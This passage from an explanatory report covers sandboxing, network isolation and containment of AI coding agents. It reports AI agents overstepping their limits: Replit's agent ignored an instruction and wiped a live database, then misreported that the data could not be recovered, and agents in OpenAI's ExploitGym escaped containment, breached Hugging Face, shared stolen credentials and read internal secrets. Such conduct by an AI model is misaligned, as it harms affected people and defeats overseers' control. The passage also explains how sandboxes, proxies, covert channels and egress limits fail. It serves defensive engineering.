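An agent can also start copies of itself. When ARTEMIS noticed something interesting, it assigned a sub-agent to investigate while the main search continued, with up to eight sub-agents working at once. One of the professionals noted a vulnerable server but never returned to it, and others later reported it. Some OpenAI researchers now routinely work with many agents. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of them ran at least four at once, and over 10% ran at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language account of the company's November figures.

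Copies help most when the work divides into independent parts. METR's example is a thousand one-hour math problems, which it counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand workers could do them at once. Debugging a complex system is different, because each fix may reveal a problem that nobody could have worked on earlier. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, N copies speed up the whole by a factor of at most

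1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a quarter of the work must be done in sequence, 16 copies of an agent finish at most 3.4 times as fast as one, and adding more copies can never make the work more than four times as fast. The developer's review is often one of the steps that must be done in sequence. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among 16 of them is much weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement among 16 people.

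Agents don't get tired or bored, so an agent can check the 300th image as carefully as the first. Anthropic's human testers, by contrast, blocked fewer dangerous commands as the prompts went on. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long run its scaffold has to summarize or discard earlier work and may lose an important detail. Agents can also stop early, as some did in Lin and colleagues' study, leaving much of the network unexplored.

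This extra labor may not be cheap. Lin and colleagues compare an ARTEMIS version that cost $18 an hour with professionals at $60, but the $18 version came seventh. The second-place version cost $59 an hour, and neither figure includes the cost of the person who monitored the agents throughout. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it spent the full budget every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950, while the average project was worth a little under $600. Most projects finished below the limit, so the true cost was lower, but a client would also have to pay someone to identify the acceptable results.

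Agents don't reliably solve harder problems when given larger budgets. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimized heavily. People spend an estimated $2,500 for each further 1% improvement. With up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. METR sees a pattern in which agents are often better value than people on small, simple jobs but fall behind as budgets and difficulty grow.

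### Two cases of lost data

Retrying only works if the agent can undo the failed attempt. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, which also hosts the finished applications. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he did so with Replit's rollback function. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones.

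The same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder on his Windows computer. By his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. When Windows moves a file to a folder that doesn't exist, it may give the file the folder's name. The agent moved the files one by one, and each overwrote the one before it. Listing the destination after the first command would have revealed the error before any files were overwritten.

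Neither agent was under attack, and both had permission to do what they did. Lemkin's instruction was only text in a prompt, and the database could not enforce it. The two cases, both involving models from 2025, don't show how often such accidents happen. People also cause them. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a code-hosting company, deleted the live database while trying to repair a copy of it, and the company lost about six hours of data.

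An agent can do this kind of damage faster than a person can, and several copies can do it in several places at once. If the developer's agent deletes the wrong folder while she is at lunch, her chance of recovering it depends mostly on whether she has a backup that the agent's account can't change.

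## Sandboxes: process limits, containers and virtual machines

A sandbox is an environment whose limits are enforced from outside the programs that run in it. If the developer runs her agent in one, the agent can no longer access everything her account can, and she can block its access to her backup without giving the agent a separate account. Her own windows and applications work as before, so a command that works when she types it may fail when the agent runs it.

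The limits can apply to a single process, a container or a whole virtual machine. The three differ mainly in how much the agent still shares with the laptop.

### One forbidden read

On a Linux laptop, a planted instruction could lead the agent to run `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, which would print the developer's private key. Without a sandbox, the command would succeed because her account owns the file. The scaffold could instead restrict each command with Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that lets a process limit itself without administrator privileges.

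1. The scaffold starts a new process for the command. Before this process loads any program the model chose, it gives the kernel a list of folders it may use, here the system's programs and the project folder.
2. The process loads `cat`. The restriction stays attached to the process, which has no way to remove it.
3. `cat` requests the key file. The kernel compares the account with the file's rules, which permit the read. It then checks the process's own list, finds no folder there that contains the key, and returns an error.
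4. `cat` prints "Permission denied", and the scaffold passes that text to the model.

The model might then write a Python script to open the file, but that fails too, because every process that a restricted process starts inherits the restriction. Rewording the command, which gets past a deny rule, doesn't help, and neither does `sudo`. An ordinary process must give up the ability to gain privileges before it can use Landlock, so `sudo` won't run as administrator inside the sandbox even with the right password.

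If U is the set of actions the account permits and R is the set the sandbox's rules permit, a sandboxed process may directly perform only

U ∩ R

A process can add rules to itself, but they can only shrink this set of permitted actions. The formula covers what the process may do itself (its permission) but not everything it can cause to happen (its authority), because a program outside the sandbox may still act on its requests.

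### Limits on one process

Landlock controls access to files, some network connections and some communication between programs. Linux sandboxes usually combine it with other mechanisms or use others instead. Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. It can block a whole type of request, such as loading new code into the kernel, but it can't look up the file name in a request to open a file. Namespaces give a process its own view of the system. The tool bubblewrap uses namespaces to start a program in a view where the SSH folder doesn't exist, so the program gets "No such file" instead of "Permission denied". On macOS, Seatbelt applies a written profile to a process and everything it starts.

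*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox for agents that splits enforcement between the kernel and a supervisor, a separate program outside the sandbox. The kernel uses Landlock or seccomp to enforce rules that can be settled in advance, such as which folders a command may read. When a decision depends on what the program does while it runs, such as which server it tries to contact, the kernel pauses the request and notifies the supervisor.

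If Sandlock's supervisor approved an address and then let the original request continue, another part of the program could change the address before the connection was made. The supervisor therefore copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. If it can't decide safely, it refuses the request.

Sandlock can also hold a command's file changes in a separate layer until the developer accepts or discards them. This would have let Gupta discard the moves that overwrote his files. It wouldn't have restored Lemkin's database, because Sandlock can't undo effects that reach another system over the network.

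Another feature splits a task into stages with different limits. One stage might read private data without a network connection, while the next has a connection but receives only what the first passes to it. This limits what a planted instruction can do. However, a hijacked stage can still pass on misleading text, and someone has to divide the task sensibly.

Wang and Zheng, who developed Sandlock, ran ten simple tests of what it allowed and refused, and it passed all ten. The tests did not include a determined attempt to escape. On their workstation, a command took about 6 milliseconds to start under Sandlock, about 5 of which Sandlock added. The container system Docker took about 44 times as long. The database program Redis ran at about its normal speed under Sandlock and at about 76% of that speed in Docker.

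The difference in startup time matters most if the scaffold creates a new sandbox for every command. For 300 commands, startup would take about 80 seconds with Docker and about two with Sandlock. If the developer instead runs the agent in one container all day, startup time hardly matters.

### Containers

A container uses namespaces to give a group of processes its own view of files, other processes and the network. It normally starts from an image, a packaged set of files with the software a task needs. The developer then adds her project folder.

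With process limits, the agent can usually see the whole laptop at first, and the rules then block parts of it. If she forgets to block her browser's cookies, the agent can read them. A container starts without her home folder, so the agent can't read a file there that she forgot about. A container takes more setup, though, because it also lacks her tools, settings and logins until she adds them.

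A container still shares the host's kernel. When a program inside it opens a file or starts another program, that kernel handles the request, and a kernel bug that gives the program administrator rights may let it escape the container. Macs are an exception. Linux containers can't run on the macOS kernel, so Docker and similar tools run them inside a Linux virtual machine.

Containers can also be set up badly. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues found that when a container sandbox has weaknesses, language models can identify and exploit them.

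A hijacked agent can access anything the developer puts in its container. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex runs in a development container with Codex's own sandbox switched off, a malicious project can steal whatever the container holds, including Codex's credentials. OpenAI recommends this arrangement only for trusted projects.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, which runs on simulated hardware provided by a program called a hypervisor. If the agent gains administrator rights inside the virtual machine, those rights don't extend to the laptop. To break out of the virtual machine, the agent needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in a connection between the two systems, such as a shared folder. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation among its options. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*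 recommends such isolated machines for code that agents generate.

Many agent sandboxes use microVMs, which leave out most of the hardware and software that an ordinary virtual machine simulates. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes one for Macs. Typing `sidekernel` in a project folder starts a small Linux system and shares the folder with it. The agent can use a command to ask for other files, and the developer approves or refuses in a window outside the virtual machine. A program on the Mac adds Claude's login credentials to the agent's outgoing requests, so the agent normally has no copy to steal.

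Prasakis, who wrote SideKernel, checked it and four similar products for 23 features that make a sandbox easier to use. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes, Docker's own microVM product, each had 19, and the other three had 12. The tests didn't measure speed or resistance to attack, and nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security. The project is more useful as an example of how to make a virtual machine convenient than as evidence that this one is secure.

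| | Process limits | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | The laptop's | The laptop's (on Linux) | Its own |
| Files in view | The laptop's, minus whatever the rules block | The image, plus folders the developer adds | Its own disk, plus folders the developer adds |
| What has to work correctly | The kernel and the sandbox's rules | The kernel and the container software | The hypervisor and any connections to the laptop |
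| Startup time in Wang and Zheng's comparison | About 6 ms for Sandlock, 30 ms for bubblewrap | About 300 ms for Docker | About 100 ms for Firecracker, a microVM |
| Setup effort according to Anthropic | Minimal to low | Medium to high | High |

A microVM can start faster than a container, so stronger isolation isn't always slower. The larger drawback may be that it rules out some work. SideKernel runs Linux, so an agent inside it can't test a native Mac application. A developer who writes Mac software may have to use Seatbelt instead. Prasakis doesn't claim that Seatbelt is always weaker than a microVM, because that depends on which attacks one wants to stop.

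The agent can also run on someone else's computer. Codex's cloud version uses containers that OpenAI manages, and Claude Code's uses virtual machines that Anthropic manages. The agent then can't reach the laptop's files, but it is limited to what the developer has uploaded or connected.

Many people run coding agents without a sandbox. In an informal survey of 68 users, Prasakis found that 26 currently ran their agent in a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never done so. Of those 35, 21 had never considered it. A third of the 68 worked in security, so Prasakis expects the true share of sandbox users to be lower. But 7 of the 35 said that their agent's built-in sandbox was enough, so some of the apparent non-users did have one. The survey doesn't provide a reliable rate, but it suggests that inconvenience isn't the only obstacle.

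### What coding agents restrict by default

Built-in sandboxes mostly work at the process level. The table compares the defaults of Claude Code, Codex and the agent in Zed, a code editor, on the developer's own machine.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reading | Nearly the whole computer | Broad, unless a profile blocks specific files | Most of the file system |
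| Writing | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders |
| Version history in `.git` | Writable, except for settings and hooks | Read-only | Read-only |
| Network | No sites until someone approves them | Off | Off until the user approves access |

Anthropic's auto mode reviews actions before they run, but turning it on doesn't turn on the sandbox. Zed made its sandbox the default in release 1.14.

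With these defaults, all three agents can read the SSH key in the earlier example. The sandboxes mainly prevent changes outside the project and connections to other computers. This makes some sense, because programs need to read files from all over a computer, and a stolen key does less harm if the agent can't send it anywhere. But a sandbox doesn't stop the scaffold from sending whatever the agent reads to the model's provider.

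A sandbox may cover only some of an agent's tools. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. It doesn't cover the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files, the local servers that supply extra tools, or hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points. If the developer blocks the SSH folder only in the sandbox settings, `cat` can't read a key stored there, but the file-reading tool may still be able to. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, the Zed editor's sandbox covers the agent's terminal and web-fetching tools, but not its other tools or the rest of the editor.

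Software that the sandbox depends on may also be missing, such as bubblewrap, which Claude Code needs on Linux. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, but a company can change a setting so that Claude Code refuses to start instead. Zed may also run commands without the sandbox, with a warning. On Windows, Claude Code and Zed can sandbox commands only inside Windows' built-in Linux system. Codex also has a sandbox for Windows itself, which OpenAI designed after deciding that none of the existing options would work.

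### A policy for the example laptop

The developer could set stricter rules than any of these defaults. In plain language, her policy might be:

- The agent and every program it starts may read the operating system's programs and the project folder, but nothing else in the home folder.
- They may write to the project folder and an empty temporary folder. They may not change `.git`, the agent's settings or other files that her tools load automatically.
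- They start without the API keys in her environment variables.
- They can't use the network or contact other programs on the laptop. The one exception is the scaffold's own connection to the model.
- If the sandbox can't start, nothing runs.
- Any exception needs her approval.

Under this policy, the agent can still read and rewrite her code, compile it, run any test that doesn't need the network, and write new tools for itself. It can also resize the 300 screenshots and, if the presentation is in the project folder, fix the slide.

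It can still spoil the screenshots, add a flaw to the code or delete every project file it's allowed to change. But because `.git` is read-only, she could restore everything she had already committed to her version history.

The agent can't open her tax records, log in to a company server, download a library, publish a release, use her browser or control her screen. It also can't commit its own changes, so she has to do that, which gives her a reason to review them first. She can still do all of this herself, and many of these tasks would take her only a minute.

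In Claude Code, some of these limits take only a few settings. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* gives an example that blocks Claude Code from reading the home folder but lets it read the project. To apply the limits to the file tools and hooks as well, the developer can run all of Claude Code inside a separate sandbox that Anthropic provides. That sandbox must then let Claude Code contact Anthropic's servers and write to its settings folder. Anthropic advises blocking changes to the parts of that folder that could add hooks or loosen permissions, because the next session might load those changes outside the sandbox.

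### Bad rules and helpful programs

A sandbox enforces only the rules it has. If the developer lets the agent write anywhere in her home folder, the sandbox will correctly allow it to add a stranger's key to the list of keys that can log in to her laptop. Even a narrow rule can fail if a folder's name points somewhere else by the time the rule takes effect, for example because the agent has replaced an approved folder with a link to a sensitive one. Zed says its sandbox detects this kind of swap and refuses to run the command.

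Programs outside the sandbox can be a bigger problem, because they may do things for the agent that it can't do itself. Docker, for example, uses a background program with administrator rights to start and manage containers, and other programs send it requests through a socket, a local communication channel. Anthropic warns that giving a sandboxed command access to Docker's socket effectively gives it access to the whole machine. The helper program that holds the developer's unlocked SSH key creates a similar risk if the agent can contact it.

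On macOS, programs can control one another through messages called Apple Events. Claude Code's sandbox blocks these by default, because a command could use them to open another application outside the sandbox. Some services that accept connections only from the same computer, such as debugging tools, don't require a password and could also act for the agent. On Linux, Claude Code blocks access to local sockets only if the user has installed an optional seccomp filter.

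This is the confused deputy problem again, so the developer has to consider what every program the agent can contact will do for it.

### Files that run later

The agent can also write a file inside the sandbox that something outside later runs. Suppose it adds a command to the project's `Makefile`, which contains the commands for building the developer's program. The sandbox limits what the new command can do when the agent tests it, but when the developer types `make` in her own terminal, the command runs with all of her account's access.

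She may not have to type anything. Some editors compile parts of a project in the background to check for errors, which can run code from the project. Git can run hooks when she commits her work, and some terminals call Git every time they display a new line.

Coding agents protect some of the files most likely to cause this. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to Git hooks, shell startup files and certain editor settings, even inside the project folder. No list can cover every such file, because the developer wants the agent to edit build scripts and source code.

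If a virtual machine shares the project folder with the laptop, the agent's code can still reach the laptop. The agent may have no way through the hypervisor, but its code will run when the developer starts the program on the laptop. She can read the changes first, or build and test the project inside the sandbox too, but she will probably want to use the program outside it at some point.

### Kernel bugs

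Process limits and containers depend on the host's kernel, which is large and has had security bugs. Seccomp can reduce the risk by blocking kernel requests that the agent doesn't need, since a program can't exploit a bug in code it can't reach. A virtual machine handles most of the agent's requests in its own kernel and exposes a smaller part of the host. Hypervisors have bugs too, so a virtual machine reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

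Wang and Zheng assume that the kernel works correctly and recommend a microVM for hostile code from different customers on one machine. Against ordinary mistakes and simple planted instructions, better rules for process limits would probably help the developer more than a separate kernel. The agent in Anthropic's log that went looking for API tokens didn't exploit any bug, and process limits would have stopped it if the rules had covered the right files and environment variables. The developer has more need of a separate kernel if she runs code from people she doesn't trust, or an agent skilled enough to find kernel bugs and willing to use them.

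### Exceptions for useful work

A strict sandbox blocks many legitimate commands, so people make exceptions to get their work done. For example, Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests running the necessary Docker commands outside it. An exception for `docker *` covers every Docker command. Even an exception for one project's Docker commands can be risky, because the agent may be able to edit the file that defines what Docker runs.

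Claude Code can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. In its manual mode, the developer has to approve the retry, so the protection depends on her attention again. If she already has a rule that allows every `curl` command, a `curl` retry runs without a prompt. She can turn off retries, but then she has to run some commands herself or add permanent exceptions.

Widening one sandbox rule is safer than running a command outside the sandbox. If a tool needs to write to one more folder, the developer can allow that folder and keep all the other limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* recommends the same approach for Codex. Most tasks need an exception for network access, because without it the agent can't download a library, read current documentation or upload its work. The developer therefore soon has to decide which other computers the agent may contact.

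## Network isolation

Without a network connection, the agent's code can directly affect only the laptop. For example, the agent cannot use the developer's SSH key to log in to other machines. A connection lets the code affect any system that accepts its credentials or acts on its requests.

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfigured test environment. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

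The network also brings text in. Wang and Zheng warn about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out, a combination known as the "lethal trifecta". Switching off the network stops the agent from sending data out and from loading new web pages, but a project the developer downloaded earlier may still contain planted instructions.

### Four levels of access

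The developer could run the agent on a disconnected machine, with no network cable and no working Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. She could keep the laptop online but switch off networking in the agent's sandbox. She could also permit only the destinations on an allow-list, or leave the network open.

| | No connection | Networking off in the sandbox | Allow-list | Open access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the model | Only a model on the machine itself | Yes, through the scaffold's own connection | Yes | Yes |
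| Installing packages | From copies someone carries in | From copies already on the laptop | From listed registries | From anywhere |
| Reading documentation | Copies someone carries in | Copies already on the laptop | Listed sites | Any public site |
| Publishing code | A person carries it out and uploads it | The developer uploads it | To a listed service, with a credential | To any service that accepts the agent's credentials |

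Of the setups in the first two columns, the sandbox with networking off is less isolated, because the scaffold outside it still exchanges text with the model's provider. Some providers also offer a web search that runs on their own servers, which may keep working when the agent's commands have no network access.

The developer can change the level of network access during a task. Wang and Zheng point out that installing packages requires the network, but that the tests run afterwards shouldn't have access to it. Their sandbox, Sandlock, can detect when the test program starts and cut off the network from then on. Installation remains risky because many packages run their own scripts during that step, when the network is still available.

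### A permitted request and a refused one

Suppose the developer permits two destinations, `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`. Python's installer, `pip`, finds packages at the first and downloads them from the second, so it needs both. The sandbox has no network access except to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the programs inside. Details vary between products, but a permitted request typically works like this:

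1. The agent runs `pip install requests`, which installs a common Python library. `pip` finds the proxy's address in an environment variable and asks the proxy to connect it to `pypi.org`.
2. The proxy compares the name with the allow-list and finds a match.
3. The proxy looks up the name in the domain name system, the internet's directory, which returns a numerical address. The program in the sandbox doesn't make any lookup itself.
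4. The proxy connects to that address and passes data in both directions. Because `pip` and the site encrypt their messages, the proxy can see the site's name and the amount of data, but not the contents.
5. The site returns a list of available files. `pip` then goes through the same steps with `files.pythonhosted.org` to download the one it needs.

To the site, this looks like any other request from the laptop.

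Next, the agent tries to read the library's documentation at `requests.readthedocs.io`. The proxy finds no match for that name, so it returns an error without doing a DNS lookup or opening a connection. The scaffold passes the error to the model, and the agent can ask the developer to permit the site. In Zed, she can permit it for one action, for the rest of the conversation or permanently.

A program that tries to bypass the proxy also fails, because the sandbox gives it no other route. This blocks some harmless programs too. Zed warns that SSH and other tools that don't use the proxy settings may fail even after the developer has approved the host. In Windows' built-in Linux system, Zed can't limit access to particular hosts, so the developer has to either block all network access or allow all of it.

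### Names, addresses and the contents of a request

The owner of a site can change the address behind its name, so a name on the allow-list may later lead to a different computer. Sandlock therefore looks up each permitted name once, when the sandbox starts, and accepts only the addresses it received then. This rules out patterns such as `*.npmjs.org`, which Zed accepts, because Sandlock can't look up every name that matches a pattern. Fixing the addresses at the start could also interrupt a long session if a service moves to new ones.

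Even a fixed address is a coarse limit, because many sites and customers can share it. Wang and Zheng call a list of addresses and ports "necessary but not sufficient", and Sandlock can also check the host, path and method of a web request. The method shows, for example, whether a request fetches a page or submits data. With these checks, the developer could let the agent read one project on her code-hosting service but not upload to it.

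The proxy can check these details for an encrypted site only if it decrypts each request and encrypts it again. For this to work, programs in the sandbox have to trust the sandbox's own certificate authority. The proxy can then read everything the agent sends, including passwords, so the developer has to trust the proxy too. If she doesn't set this up, Sandlock can restrict which encrypted sites the agent contacts but not what it does there.

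The rules must also cover every tool that can send data. A limit on the agent's browsing tool does little if its shell can connect to anything. Pirch and colleagues therefore recommend applying the same controls to browsing, APIs, messaging, email, shell commands and add-ons. Of the four agents they examined, only NemoClaw, which runs an existing agent inside a restricted environment, filtered its traffic this broadly. IronClaw had an allow-list for some tools, and OpenClaw and Nanobot had no network filtering.

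### What permitted services can do for the agent

An agent restricted to an allow-list can still reach systems that aren't on it, because the permitted services can connect to them on its behalf. Suppose the developer permits a package registry, her code-hosting service and a web reader, which fetches any public page and returns it as plain text. She also gives the agent a token for uploading code. The agent can then upload files that other people can download from the code host, and each upload starts a pipeline that installs the new code on a live server. The agent can also use the web reader to contact sites that aren't on her list.

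In this graph, an arrow means that the first party can send data or requests to the second on the agent's behalf:

```
agent --> package registry
agent --> code host --> other users
          code host --> pipeline --> live server
agent --> web reader --> public websites

office desktop --> payroll server
```

To find everything the agent can reach, one starts at the agent and keeps adding whatever the arrows lead to:

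- One step away are the package registry, the code host and the web reader.
- Two steps away are the code host's other users, the pipeline and public websites.
- Three steps away is the live server, and no arrows lead on from there.

The allow-list has three entries, but the agent can reach seven nodes in the graph. It can't reach the payroll server. The graph has no arrow out of the registry, because the agent has no credential for publishing packages.

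The result resembles the outer limit that Miller calls TA, since it is based on the assumption that every service passes on whatever it can. Credentials and the services' actual behavior may narrow it. If the agent's token only lets it read from the code host, it can't send anything to other users or start the pipeline, and four nodes remain. If the developer also replaces the web reader with a downloaded copy of the documentation, only the registry and the code host are left, and she then has to publish releases herself.

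Messaging services have the same problem, because the same server carries messages to both coworkers and strangers. Pirch and colleagues suggest limiting which accounts an agent may contact, which a list of servers can't do.

### The confinement problem

Computer scientists studied a version of this problem long before there were AI agents. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else owns. The customer wants the program to do its work without passing the data to anyone else, including the program's owner. Wrong results are evidence that the program did its work badly, but the customer usually has no sign that it leaked the data.

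Lampson's simplest rule is total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. He considers this impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system count as calls and can leak data. A second rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call other programs, but any that the customer doesn't trust must also be confined.

The developer can't confine her code-hosting service, so under this rule she has to trust it or do without it. Trusting it means believing that it won't leak her data or help a confined program leak it. Even an honest code host might fail that test, because its purpose is to share files between users.

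A program may leak a customer's private data through channels that have another purpose. It may write the data to a file that the program's owner can read later, or encode it in the bill for its services, which the owner has to receive. Lampson calls the bill a legitimate channel because it is supposed to carry information to the owner, though not the customer's private data.

A covert channel carries information through something that was never meant to carry it. In Lampson's example, a confined program varies how heavily it uses the computer, and another program running at the same time observes the effect on the machine's speed. Shmatikov's course slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describe timing channels, which carry information in when something happens rather than in what happens. Such a channel may be slow and noisy, but Lampson notes that a suitable encoding can still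 get data through reliably.

One can limit the capacity of a legitimate channel by limiting the choices it offers. If a bill can show any of N amounts, it carries at most

log₂ N bits

A bill with 1,024 possible amounts can leak 10 bits. Lampson estimates that suitably restricted bills would leak a few bits or tens of bits. To reduce the leak to zero, he proposes what he calls masking, in which the customer determines the bill from published prices and the program's owner can refuse the job.

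The developer could apply masking to package downloads. She would approve a list of exact packages and versions, and a program outside the sandbox would download them. The agent wouldn't write any part of those requests, so it couldn't put her data in them. It also couldn't try a new library until she added it to the list.

Lampson doubts that anyone will find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. This is probably not the developer's most urgent problem, because a covert channel needs a receiver who knows what to look for, and an agent that has merely made a mistake has none. An attacker who plants a simple instruction is more likely to have the agent send data in an ordinary web request, which the proxy can refuse. Covert channels matter more to someone who guards very valuable data against a skilled attacker, or who tests a model that might cooperate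 with other programs.

### Limits on volume

Blocking a covert channel can be expensive, since the system may have to slow the program down or generate extra disk activity to hide its behavior. Lampson suggests a cheaper method for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit how much data the channel can carry. The same approach works for ordinary network connections. If a group of machines can send at most r bytes per second, copying S bytes out takes at least

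t = S / r

With a limit of one megabyte per second, sending one terabyte takes about 11.6 days. A gigabit connection at full speed carries 125 megabytes per second and would take about two hours and 13 minutes. The limit has to apply to the machines' combined traffic, because ten machines with separate limits of one megabyte per second could together send ten megabytes per second.

The delay gives people time to notice the transfer. If the company's monitoring has an independent 20% chance of detecting it each day, the chance that it goes unnoticed for 11 days is 0.8^11, or about 9%. A two-hour transfer might well finish before anyone looked. But if the monitoring doesn't cover the connection being used, it will miss the transfer on all 11 days.

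Limits on upload speed protect only large files. The developer's SSH key file is about 400 bytes, so the agent can send it in less than a thousandth of a second at one megabyte per second. To protect the key, she has to keep it out of the sandbox or restrict where the agent can send data.

The weights of a large language model, the numbers that make up the trained model, are much better suited to this protection because they can fill terabytes, while the text the model produces is small. One megabyte per second is enough for about a million characters of English text, so a limit can greatly slow the theft of the weights without delaying most legitimate answers. A service with millions of users would need a higher limit.

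### Anthropic's limits for model weights

Anthropic listed egress bandwidth controls among its security enhancements in a May 2025 report. Its February 2026 risk report describes these controls as limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments, which make copying "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The description doesn't give a rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a copy would take.

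The bandwidth limits were still in place in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's summary of the company's next risk report. They are one of ten controls that Anthropic lists for its weights. The public version of the report omits caveats on six of the ten without identifying them, so the limits may have an undisclosed weakness. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) groups weight security with sandboxing under "blocking interventions" in the chapter on misaligned models, so the company seems to regard weight security as a protection against its own models as well as against human thieves.

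Anthropic intends these controls to stop most attackers without state backing, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. The controls aren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that develop new attacks. According to the researcher, Anthropic believes that no developer of leading models can yet defend against such attackers.

Under another control on the February list, sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. If the developer's company did this, a thief who copied her SSH key couldn't use it from his own computer. An agent on her laptop still could, as long as the laptop was on an approved network.

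### Physically disconnected machines

A bandwidth limit only slows copying over a network. Disconnecting the machine prevents it, but is much less convenient. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the company's safety and security goals, describes a project to simulate isolated networks on a very small scale and estimate how much they would reduce productivity. These networks would not be completely cut off, because the design includes "green lines" for limited remote connections.

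In May 2026, Anthropic was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, the company had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure how much isolation reduces productivity. Anthropic now plans to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future". The project put little work into physical security, and the October update gives no figure for the lost productivity.

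Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security work, already runs on restricted networks in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Its users need security clearances and work from accredited networks. In February, Anthropic wasn't monitoring how they used it. Isolation can make it harder for a provider to notice misuse, though Anthropic doesn't give isolation as its reason for not monitoring.

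A disconnected machine still receives data when someone brings in a package on a USB stick, and finished code leaves the same way. The person carrying the stick takes the place of the proxy and has to decide what may go in and out.

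## Containing models in testing and in deployment

Containment means keeping a model's effects within the boundary its operator intended. Software may enforce that boundary, for example by blocking the network, but sometimes the boundary exists only in a prompt or in the operator's assumptions. Most agents have at least one link to other systems, and in 2026 several used such links to reach systems their operators had meant to keep closed to them.

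Most of the failures described here happened in tests of models' hacking skills. Companies often run these tests without classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, because testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses to attack anything. The sandbox then has to contain the model without that protection.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. To contain the agents, OpenAI gave each run its own container with no direct internet access, according to its technical report on the incident. The agents got their software from an internal service that kept copies of public packages, so containment depended on that service passing on only packages.

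The service had flaws that its maker didn't know about, and from July 8 agents exploited them to reach the public internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into its production systems, which serve real customers, using credentials that users had exposed online and flaws in the company's own systems. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some.

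The separation between runs failed as well. Agents that should have worked alone left one another messages on the package service. On July 10 one agent posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials there, which made them available to agents in other runs.

The agents ran code on 41 workers, the programs that process datasets in Hugging Face's production system. They gained the equivalent of administrator control over one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. The daily totals in Hugging Face's report add up to 17,613 actions, according to Dubach's personal blog. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

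Hugging Face noticed the attack first and cut off the agents' access on July 13. Three days later it disclosed an attack "by an autonomous AI agent" without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI received the alert that led it to the cause, which was about a separate attack by agents on its own research systems. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. One agent solved a challenge that was actually part of the test at 17:34. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

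OpenAI could have stopped the agents much earlier. In late May, agents reached the internet through the package service, and an internal team saw some of this. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic overloaded the package service, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7, but agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8.

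Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the messages between agents.

After July 19, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, required workloads in that research environment to run in virtual machines, and removed the environment's package service. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused some other training for two weeks, and in mid-August its largest planned runs were still on hold.

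### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, which involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500.

The exercises used an environment from Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation and had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet, and neither company had noticed.

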